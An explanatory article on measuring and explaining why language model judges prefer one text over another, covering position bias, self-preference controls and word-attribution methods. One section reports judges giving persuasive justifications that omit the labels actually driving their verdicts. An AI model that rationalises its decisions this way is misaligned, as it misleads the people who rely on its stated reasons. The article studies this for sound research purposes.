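# Explainable AI methods for diagnosing why a language model prefers one text over another

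## How a model's preference between two texts is measured and explained

Explainable AI research tries to find out why a model produced a particular output. People increasingly use large language models to decide which of two texts is better. A model can compare thousands of summaries, answers or cover letters in the time a person needs for a few. However, many models systematically favour the text in a particular position in the prompt, and many favour text they wrote themselves. To trace such a bias to its cause, researchers can score individual words, rewrite the texts, or examine the numbers the model computes as it reads. All of these methods start by measuring the preference itself.

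### Judges and reward models

A *judge* is a language model prompted, without further training, to score a text or pick the better of two. A *reward model* is trained to give a text a single score for how much people would prefer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. They then train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer.

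Reward models exist mainly to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot writes answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, engineers use the best-scoring answers as training examples. Judges now do some of this work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies them as the source of the reward signal on open-ended tasks. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers, and trained 66 small models to see what difference the selection made. Judges are also used to rank competing chatbots on benchmarks and, more recently, by employers to screen job applications.

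### From answer probabilities to a preference score

A judge's prompt typically ends with a request for one letter, A or B. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses this method for summaries of news articles. The probabilities distinguish a judge that gives A 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99, even though both answer A.

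It helps to convert the probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of zero mean indifference, 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.80, and −1.39 to a probability of 0.20. The convenience comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each text has a score s, and the chance that text A wins depends only on the difference between the scores:

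P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The log-odds of choosing text A over text B are the difference between their scores, s(A) − s(B). A difference of 0 gives A a 0.5 probability of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Reward model training uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. It minimises −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), which gives a penalty of 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers cannot affect the result. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two scores shows which answer the model prefers but not which features of the answers produced the gap.

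Some commercial models used as judges return the chosen letter without its probability. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles such models by counting the chosen letter as probability 1 and the other as 0. This makes the log-odds from a single query infinite, so a usable score requires counts over many queries. If a judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probabilities of the final letter also depend on the particular reasoning it wrote.

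### Position bias and a worked pair

A judge model that reads two texts in one prompt can show *position bias*, a tendency to choose the text in a particular position regardless of its content. The standard remedy is to run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts, and combine the results.

Take a judge that compares two summaries of the same news article, one that it wrote itself and one by another model.

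| Order of presentation | Probability of choosing its own summary | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Own summary first | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Own summary second | 0.60 | 0.41 |

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) model the log-odds of a choice as the sum of q, the difference between the texts, and b, an order effect that changes sign when the texts swap places. If the log-odds of choosing a text are 1.39 when it comes first and 0.41 when it comes second, then q + b = 1.39 and q − b = 0.41. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives q = 0.90, and half their difference gives b = 0.49.

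The *preference score* is the judge's log-odds of choosing one text over the other, averaged over both orders of presentation. Here it is 0.90 in favour of the judge's own summary, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 with the effect of position removed. If this judge had no preference between two summaries, it would still pick the first one 62% of the time.

Panickssery and colleagues averaged the two probabilities instead of the two log-odds, as did Chen and colleagues. The choice makes little difference for this pair, since the average of 0.80 and 0.60 is 0.70, with log-odds of 0.85. It matters much more for a judge with a strong position bias. If the text part stays at 0.90 and the position part rises to 2, the two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.25. Their average is 0.60, with log-odds of 0.40, which is less than half of the text part. *OSCAR* (2026) warns of a related error in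 ranking systems, where leaving position out of the model can make a judge's position bias look like a weak response to quality.

The split assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders. A single pair can't be used to test this, because two measurements always fit two unknowns. Gondara and colleagues checked it independently by giving judges two copies of the same text, so that any verdict except a tie could only reflect position. On a verdict scale from −2 to +2, the judge Nemotron's bias towards the first slot was 0.89 when measured by swapping the order and 0.92 when measured with identical texts. The judges DeepSeek and Qwen showed a bias of 0.33 towards the second slot when the order was swapped, but called a tie on more than 95% of the identical pairs.

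Recent judge models differ widely in how much the order of the texts affects their choices. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 did not choose the same text in both orders. It chose whichever text came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker position preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tested whether order affected the overall preferences of eight judges, and only GPT-5.4 showed no statistically detectable effect in both test conditions. Small models can be affected far more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 76% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's verdicts did not reverse when the answers were swapped, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

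The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is most pronounced when the two texts are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this even if the position effect is the same for every pair. A position effect of 0.49 raises a 50% chance of choosing a text to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. A verdict from a single ordering is therefore least reliable for close pairs.

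### Preferring one's own text, recognising it, and preferring a feature it has

The preference score of 0.90 applies to two particular summaries. Chen and colleagues model a judge's score for a text as the text's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it, and the 0.90 alone doesn't separate the two. The judge's own summary may be better, so estimates of the bias vary with the controls researchers apply.

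People tend to confuse three ideas, even when the texts being compared are equal in quality. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to choose or score highly text that it generated itself. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues define both only by behaviour and don't claim that the model has a notion of itself. They also note that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. The third idea is a preference for some *feature* that the judge's own writing happens to have. A feature is a describable property of a text, such as length, headings or hedging.

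Suppose that the judge in the worked pair writes short summaries and scores short summaries highly whoever wrote them. It would show self-preference in every test that compares its own summaries with longer ones, and its measured score would be the same as if authorship had influenced its choices. But it might do no better than chance at identifying which summary it had written, and it would choose another model's summary over its own if the other were shorter.

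In a realistic hiring example, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them. When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average on a ten-point scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own. The researchers then measured stylistic properties of the letters and used regression to see which were associated with high scores. Readability and closeness to the wording of the job advertisement accounted for much of the difference in scores, and evaluators often rewarded the same properties. Once the regression accounted for these features, little evidence remained of a separate "writer fingerprint". Regression shows only which properties accompany high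 scores, and changing one property while holding the rest of the letter fixed would be a stronger test of whether it causes them. Still, the result makes these features a serious alternative to self-preference as an explanation. Researchers have also proposed other causes, including the familiarity of the wording.

### Where to look for an explanation

We can start explaining the 0.90 with the words of the two summaries. An *attribution* divides a model's output among parts of its input, so that each word receives a share of the preference score. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider such methods useful for a first inspection. They also warn that different methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that word scores do not show how the model processes the words.

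Researchers can also test properties that people can describe in words. They list the properties in which the summaries differ, rewrite one summary to change a single property, and compute the preference score again. This gives an explanation that readers can understand and act on, provided the researchers thought of the right property and the rewrite changed nothing else.

The remaining option is to examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. They may contain information that never appears in the answer. However, Barez and colleagues stress that finding information there does not prove that the model uses it; to show that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

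These approaches need different degrees of access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small change in one number would alter the output). Rewriting a summary and asking again works with black-box access, as does scoring words by deleting them, though both preference scores and word scores are easiest to compute with probabilities. Word scores based on gradients or attention need white-box access, as does nearly all work on activations. Outside researchers therefore do most of that work on models whose developers have published the weights, and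 the weights of many of the strongest judges are unpublished.

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each token position, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes information as moving up through the layers at one position and across from earlier positions to later ones. *Attention heads* move information between positions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head reads from the residual streams of the current and earlier positions and writes a weighted combination into the current one. A multi-layer perceptron, or *MLP*, then processes the information at that position alone.

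A judge model computes the probabilities of A and B from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Information from the two summaries reaches that position only through attention. Because attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, the model can use the first summary when processing the second, but cannot use the second when processing the first. Nemotron and DeepSeek have opposite position biases, which suggests that this built-in asymmetry does not by itself determine which position a judge favors.

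### Faithful and plausible explanations

The easiest way to explain a verdict is to ask the judge for its reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons mention what influenced the verdict. They attached invented labels to pairs of texts, for instance marking one as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. On pairs of creative writing, the swap changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, but its written justifications never mentioned the dates. Two of the six judges did cite the dates in about half of their justifications on factual questions, and the labels still shifted their verdicts by more than 30 points. All six judges are older models by now.

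Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for judges that systematically give persuasive reasons unrelated to the cause of their decisions. Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need an explanation, so human ratings can only measure how convincing it sounds. This applies to highlighted words and labelled internal features as much as to written reasons.

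Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the model's behaviour. One test is to erase the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to pass every such test, since any explanation simplifies, and they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. On that view, "the judge chose its own summary because it was shorter" is faithful to the extent that it helps someone predict how far the 0.90 will fall when the summary grows longer.

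## Re-testing four studies to see how much bias there is to explain

A judge can give its own answers a high win rate (the share of comparisons in which it picks them) simply because they are good. Chen and colleagues give an example from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased. But three models that had written none of the answers gave Qwen's a win rate of 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers.

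### Correcting for quality with gold labels

A *gold label* is a verdict used as the standard of quality. It can come from a checkable answer, from people or from uninvolved models. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus those answers' win rate under the gold labels. For Qwen it is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 percentage points.

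The reasoning behind the score uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If δ is the true difference in quality between two answers and b is the judge's bias towards its own, both in log-odds, then

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)] over all prompts

For a small bias b, this is roughly b times the slope of the σ curve at δ. The curve is steepest when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), so the same bias can produce very different scores depending on how good the opponent's answer is. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the judge's chance of choosing its own answer when δ is 0, but less than 2 points when δ is 3.

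Chen and colleagues found that DBG scores fell sharply with model size and concluded that larger models are fairer judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. In the Llama-3.1 family, the 8B model scored 21.6 and the 70B model scored 0.4. However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also get a high score without favoring its own answers. If it picks at random, its own answers will win about 50% of the time. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42 points.

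### Legitimate and illegitimate self-preference

Choosing one's own text is *legitimate* when the gold label agrees and *illegitimate* when an independent standard says the other text is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the measured bias along this line. They use three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons that the judge's own text wins according to the gold label.
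- LSP is the average probability the judge gives its own text in the comparisons that text should win.
- ILSP is the average probability the judge gives its own text in the comparisons that text should lose.

The bias is then

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term measures how much the judge overrates its own text when that text should lose, and the second measures how much it underrates the text when it should win. Suppose the judge's text deserves to win 60% of comparisons, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.85 when it should win (the LSP) and 0.40 when it should lose (the ILSP). The first term is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, the second is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the bias is their difference, 0.07. Because the two errors partly cancel, an LSP of 0.73 would bring the bias almost to zero, although the judge would choose its own inferior text just as often. Roytburg and colleagues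 therefore concentrate on ILSP.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) applies the distinction to maths, factual and coding questions whose answers can be checked. On the competition maths problems in MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55.2% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-3B in 1.7% (judges could also declare a tie). But the larger model's verdicts were 92.4% accurate, compared with 54.1% for the smaller one. Strong models prefer their own answers more often mainly because those answers are more often right.

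When strong models are wrong, they can still favour their own answers most of the time. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answer over a correct one 86.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. The 72B figure rests on little data because the model makes few mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 losing answers from it in their reproduction. The pattern is also weaker for code. On the short Python tasks of MBPP+, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B did so 44.1% of the time.

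### Separating self-preference from ordinary error

A second problem, which gold labels don't solve, is that a judge's wrong answers come disproportionately from questions it finds hard. A model that can't answer a question is often poor at recognising a correct answer, so it may accept its own wrong answer just as it would accept anyone else's. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who can't answer an exam question unaided and has to guess at the multiple-choice version.

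Their remedy is to ask whether the judge is any more likely to choose its own wrong answer than an equally wrong answer by another model. They call this the *evaluator quality baseline*. It works as follows:

1. Take the questions on which, according to the gold label, the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer.
2. For each question, find other models whose answers also lost to that reference answer. These answers serve as substitutes.
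3. Have the judge compare its own answer with the reference answer in both orders, and average the probability it gives its own.
4. Put a substitute in place of the judge's answer, keep the reference answer, and repeat the comparison. If there are several substitutes, average over them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The result for each question is Δ = s(own, reference) − s(substitute, reference), where s is the probability of choosing the first-named answer. The question's difficulty affects both probabilities, so it largely cancels out in the difference. A paired t-test divides the mean of Δ by its standard error, √(Var(Δ)/N), to check whether the mean is reliably above zero.

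For example, on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its own losing answers an average probability of 37.6%, compared with about 32.7% for the substitutes, which were other models' losing answers. The difference is only 4.9 percentage points, although the 37.6% looks like a serious bias on its own.

Roytburg and colleagues added this control to reproductions of four earlier studies: the summarisation experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, the gold-label experiments of Chen and colleagues, the checkable questions of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, and a 2025 study by Mahbub and Feng on disguising authorship. The reproductions covered nine datasets and 16 models. Most of the models are from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, and all are well behind the current frontier.

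### What remains after the control

The table below averages the published results for each dataset across the judges tested on it, weighting every judge equally. The excess is the probability minus the substitutes' probability.

| Dataset | Probability given to own losing answer | Excess over substitutes (points) | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
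| MBPP+ (code) | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 of 8 |
| German–English translation | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail and XSum (news summaries) | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

Most of the apparent bias disappears, but how much remains varies by judge and benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B still has an excess of 20.0 points on MATH500, 19.3 on MMLU and 10.3 on MBPP+. Llama-3.3-70B has the largest excess of any judge on MMLU, 23.3 points, but none on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong MMLU answers 12.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

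The control also reverses the relationship with size that Chen and colleagues reported. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The 0.5B model, with a DBG score of 41.7, gave its own losing answers a probability of 49.8%, close to chance, and showed an excess of −0.2 points. The 14B model, with a DBG score of 2.1, showed an excess of 9.2 points, and the 32B model 11.9. A researcher who looked inside the model with the highest DBG score for the source of its self-preference would probably be studying a model that can't judge.

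Roytburg and colleagues report 37,448 evaluation pairs and conclude that only 10.4% of self-preference exceeds the control. The remaining 89.6% is easy to misread, partly because the paper describes it in different ways. According to the introduction, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, whereas in the abstract, the results that stay significant seem to be the ones "covering 89.6%" of it. The results table supports the introduction. It has one row for each combination of judge and dataset, and the average relative reduction is 89.6% over the 50 rows outside news summarisation and 93.5% over all 54 rows.

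The abstract also reports that 51% of "examples" retain significance, but these are rows of the table, not examples, and the count is 28 of 54. The excess is zero or negative in 21 rows (39%), but the introduction gives 44%. The rows contain about 23,400 losing answers, fewer than the total number of pairs. None of these discrepancies changes the main finding.

A more important caution is that the 89.6% is a percentage of the whole probability that a judge assigns to its own losing answers. A judge that tossed coins would score 50% on this measure without favouring anyone. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) nevertheless cites the 89.6% as the share of measured self-preference caused by evaluator uncertainty. In percentage points, the average across the 50 rows falls from 38.8 to 4.8. The remaining average is small partly because judges that favour other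 models' wrong answers count as reductions of more than 100% and offset judges that favour their own. In the 28 rows with a significant excess, the excess averages about 10 points. Testing 54 rows at the 5% level would produce about three such results by chance, so most of the 28 are unlikely to be flukes.

The control also gives mixed results for a proposed remedy, having the judge write out its reasoning first. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong MATH500 answers from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with substitutes, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess on MMLU from 10.3 points to −4.8, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4. Reasoning can evidently make a judge more accurate without making it treat its own mistakes the same way as others'.

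### Uncertainty measured by entropy

If judges choose their own wrong answers mostly because they are unsure, they should be just as unsure about the substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with Shannon entropy, which for a choice between two texts is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The judge's entropy is 1 bit when it gives each text a probability of 0.5, 0.47 bits when it gives one text 0.9, and zero when it is certain. Across the experiments, a judge's average entropy on its own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with its average entropy on the substitutes. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges had higher entropy on questions they had lost than on questions they had won.

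This fits the idea that hard questions make judges uncertain regardless of who wrote the answers. It doesn't rule out self-preference, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge prefers. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.6, and gives a substitute in its place 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, even though the judge favors its own answer by 20 points. The paired differences are much better evidence than the entropies.

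### How well the substitutes match

The control is valid only if the judge's answer and its substitute differ in nothing that matters except authorship. But matching them on outcome guarantees only that both lost. On a maths problem, one wrong answer may contain a single slip at the end while another is nonsense from the first line. The gap in quality can be even wider on an open-ended task, where an answer can lose narrowly or badly.

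Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's overall win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes, so weak judges were mostly not being compared with strong models. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference. On the checkable questions, they also tried two stricter rules, one that kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer and one that kept only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 under both rules but remained clearly positive. The sign of the excess changed under at least one rule for four of the eleven judges, though all four had values within 7 points of zero.

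None of these checks controls for style. Two models can choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question and justify it very differently, one in a confident numbered list and the other in a hesitant paragraph. A judge that prefers the style it writes in will still show an excess. This is a real possibility, because Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both models' answers in a common style lowered DBG scores.

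The negative results also suggest that uncertainty and self-preference aren't the only influences on the excess, since those two alone could make it zero or positive but never reliably negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own losing news summaries 18 to 23 points less than they gave the substitutes. Either the models were biased against their own summaries, or the substitutes were better or closer to what the models prefer. The substitutes for GPT-4 came from strong models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, so a difference in quality is quite plausible.

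### Whether model-made gold labels are neutral

A program can check answers to maths, code and multiple-choice questions. For instructions, translations and summaries, Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues both relied on other language models to judge the answers. Chen and colleagues compared their gold labels with human verdicts on 100 pairs of AlpacaEval answers. The stronger model's win rate was 66% according to the gold labels and 63% according to people, but the labels matched the human verdicts on only 74 of the 100 pairs.

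That is good enough for a DBG score, which depends only on the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the substitute control requires a correct label on every pair. If a quarter of the labels are disputable, some answers labeled "losing" were better, and a judge that chose them was correct. The three gold models agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.60 and 0.68.

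Uninvolved models may also have preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. For the news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to label comparisons involving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which share its developer. If GPT-5 favoured these models, it would have labelled only their worst summaries as losing, which alone could push the excess below zero. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that model-made labels may contain biases unrelated to authorship and recommend human labels for future work. Their results on checkable questions deserve the most weight because they avoid this problem.

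### Estimates from answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare equally good answers instead of looking at losing ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately picked hard cases.

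Each model then judged the pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. Its bias is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written entirely by other models. For the baseline, the researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

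Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable bias. Seven of the 20 failed a separate test of whether they could recognise clearly better answers, so their bias scores mean little. Capability did not predict bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a bias score of 0.024, while its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a score of 0.226.

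The subtraction, as Yang and colleagues define it, does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although they argue that it does. Every pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer serving once as the target. A judge with consistent verdicts therefore chooses the target in exactly half the cases, whatever style it prefers. A judge that always picked the shorter answer and always wrote the shortest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time and the baseline target 50% of the time, for a bias score of 0.5. The baseline is still useful because it corrects for judges whose verdicts change when the order of the answers changes.

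*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gives the same answer, so no substitute is needed. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the panel did, even after corrections for position and generous scoring. For seven of them, this also held without the scoring rubric. This measure does not control for style either. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so a large part of the preference can't depend on a judge having written the exact text it is ranking.

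## Scoring words by attention, gradients and Shapley values

Some language model judges still favour their own answers after researchers control for quality and difficulty. One way to look for the cause is to identify which words in the two texts influenced the judge's choice. Attention weights are the easiest numbers to collect, because a transformer already computes them.

### Attention to one's own answers

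Chen and colleagues compared the attention of two judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Each judge received pairs of AlpacaEval answers, one from each model. For every layer, the researchers averaged the judge's attention to each answer's tokens, then averaged over all pairs.

Both judges attended more to the Instruct model's answers, which were generally better. But each judge also gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this extra attention may partly explain self-preference.

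The size of the bias doesn't fit this explanation well. The base model overrated its own answers by 25.6 percentage points relative to the gold labels, and the Instruct model by only 0.2. Yet the Instruct model gave its own answers more attention than either judge gave anything else, while the base model attended more to the competing model's answers than to its own.

The two judges were also given different prompts. The base model's prompt included two worked examples before each comparison because the model had no training in following instructions, while the Instruct model's prompt included none. The attention weights from any one position add up to one over all the tokens it can attend to, so the extra examples left less attention for the answers. Comparing the two judges' attention levels therefore mixes the effect of authorship with the effect of prompt length. Chen and colleagues do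 not state which position they measured attention from or how they combined the attention heads in a layer.

Even a cleaner measurement would leave the cause open. At position i, an attention head gives each readable token j a weight α and adds up the results:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

Here vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from token j. The weight shows how much of this vector enters the sum, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with it. A large weight on a vector close to zero changes almost nothing. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a token counts for or against an answer. A judge might attend closely to a sentence because it contains a mistake, which might count against that answer.

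Averaging attention over heads also hides differences between them. *Beyond Scores* (2026) examined Themis, a judge model built on Llama-3-8B that rates texts from one to five. Of its 1,024 attention heads, only a narrow band in layers 10 and 11 had a noticeable individual effect on the ratings, and heads within this band had opposite effects. An average over all the heads would therefore mostly reflect heads with little individual effect. To find the influential ones, researchers have to alter heads and measure how the rating changes, as they do when tracing circuits.

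### The 2019 debate about attention

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions well before language models were used as judges. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and often saw no change in the prediction, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

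Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They transferred attention weights into a simpler model to see whether the weights carried useful information about the words. The original weights improved the simpler model's performance, but alternative weights that had produced the same predictions in the original model did not work well. But on some datasets, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so attention can explain little about the predictions on those datasets.

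The dispute was never clearly resolved. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Most of the experiments used older recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism. Attention is much easier to interpret in those networks than in a transformer judge, where an average over many heads and layers has to represent the whole computation.

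### Why the target is a difference

Attribution methods avoid some of these problems by starting from the model's output and working back to the words. Researchers first have to decide which output to divide among the words. The probability of the letter A can be misleading, because some words make both letters more likely without affecting the choice between them.

Suppose the model's raw scores for the next token, called *logits*, are 2 for "A", 1 for "B" and 2 for "The", which stands in for every other token. The probability of A is 0.42. If a phrase in the prompt raises the logits of both letters by 1, the probability of A rises to 0.58, so an attribution of that probability would give the phrase a large share. But the phrase only makes the model more likely to answer with a letter, since the log-odds of A over B are 1 with or without it.

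Taking the difference removes this effect, because the other tokens cancel:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = logit of A − logit of B

Researchers can explain the preference score by presenting the two texts in both orders, computing each word's share of the log-odds in favour of the same text each time, and averaging the two shares.

A standard reward model scores each text separately, so the difference s(A) − s(B) splits into word scores for each text. A judge model processes both texts together, so a word's score can change when the other text changes. For example, a date in one summary may matter only because the other summary leaves it out.

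The verdict is a poor target for attribution if the judge writes out its reasoning first. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge filled in a reasoning field and then gave its verdict. Across 279 responses, the verdict's median probability was 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998, because the decision had already been made in the reasoning. Attributing the verdict would mainly credit that reasoning, and researchers would still have to explain how the two texts led to it.

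### Gradient times embedding

An *embedding* is the vector that represents a token at the model's input, and the gradient shows how a small change in it would alter the output. If f is the quantity to be explained and eₜ is the embedding of token t, the token's score is

bₜ = eₜ · ∂f/∂eₜ

The justification is a first-order approximation. If every embedding shrank to zero, the change in f would be roughly the sum of the scores:

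f(e) − f(0) ≈ Σₜ bₜ

The two sides are equal if f is linear. A real language model is not linear, so the gradient describes f only for inputs very close to the text, and an input of all zeros is far away.

The main advantage of gradient scores is speed. Scoring every token takes one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a similar calculation on a workstation graphics card. In their example, the ordinary run took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

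*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient times embedding to a judge that read a question, an answer and a criterion, then output True or False. It computed each answer token's score for that verdict, converted the scores into positive shares with a softmax, and used the shares to divide the reward among the tokens when training the model that wrote the answer.

Their target was the log-probability of the verdict the judge gave, instead of the difference between the log-probabilities of True and False (the log-odds). If those two verdicts take up all the probability, the gradient of ln P(True) equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 − P(True). Both targets then rank the words identically, but the log-probability gives much smaller scores when the judge is confident. When P(True) is 0.99, they are one hundredth the size of the log-odds scores. The softmax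 would turn such small scores into nearly equal shares unless its temperature were low enough to compensate.

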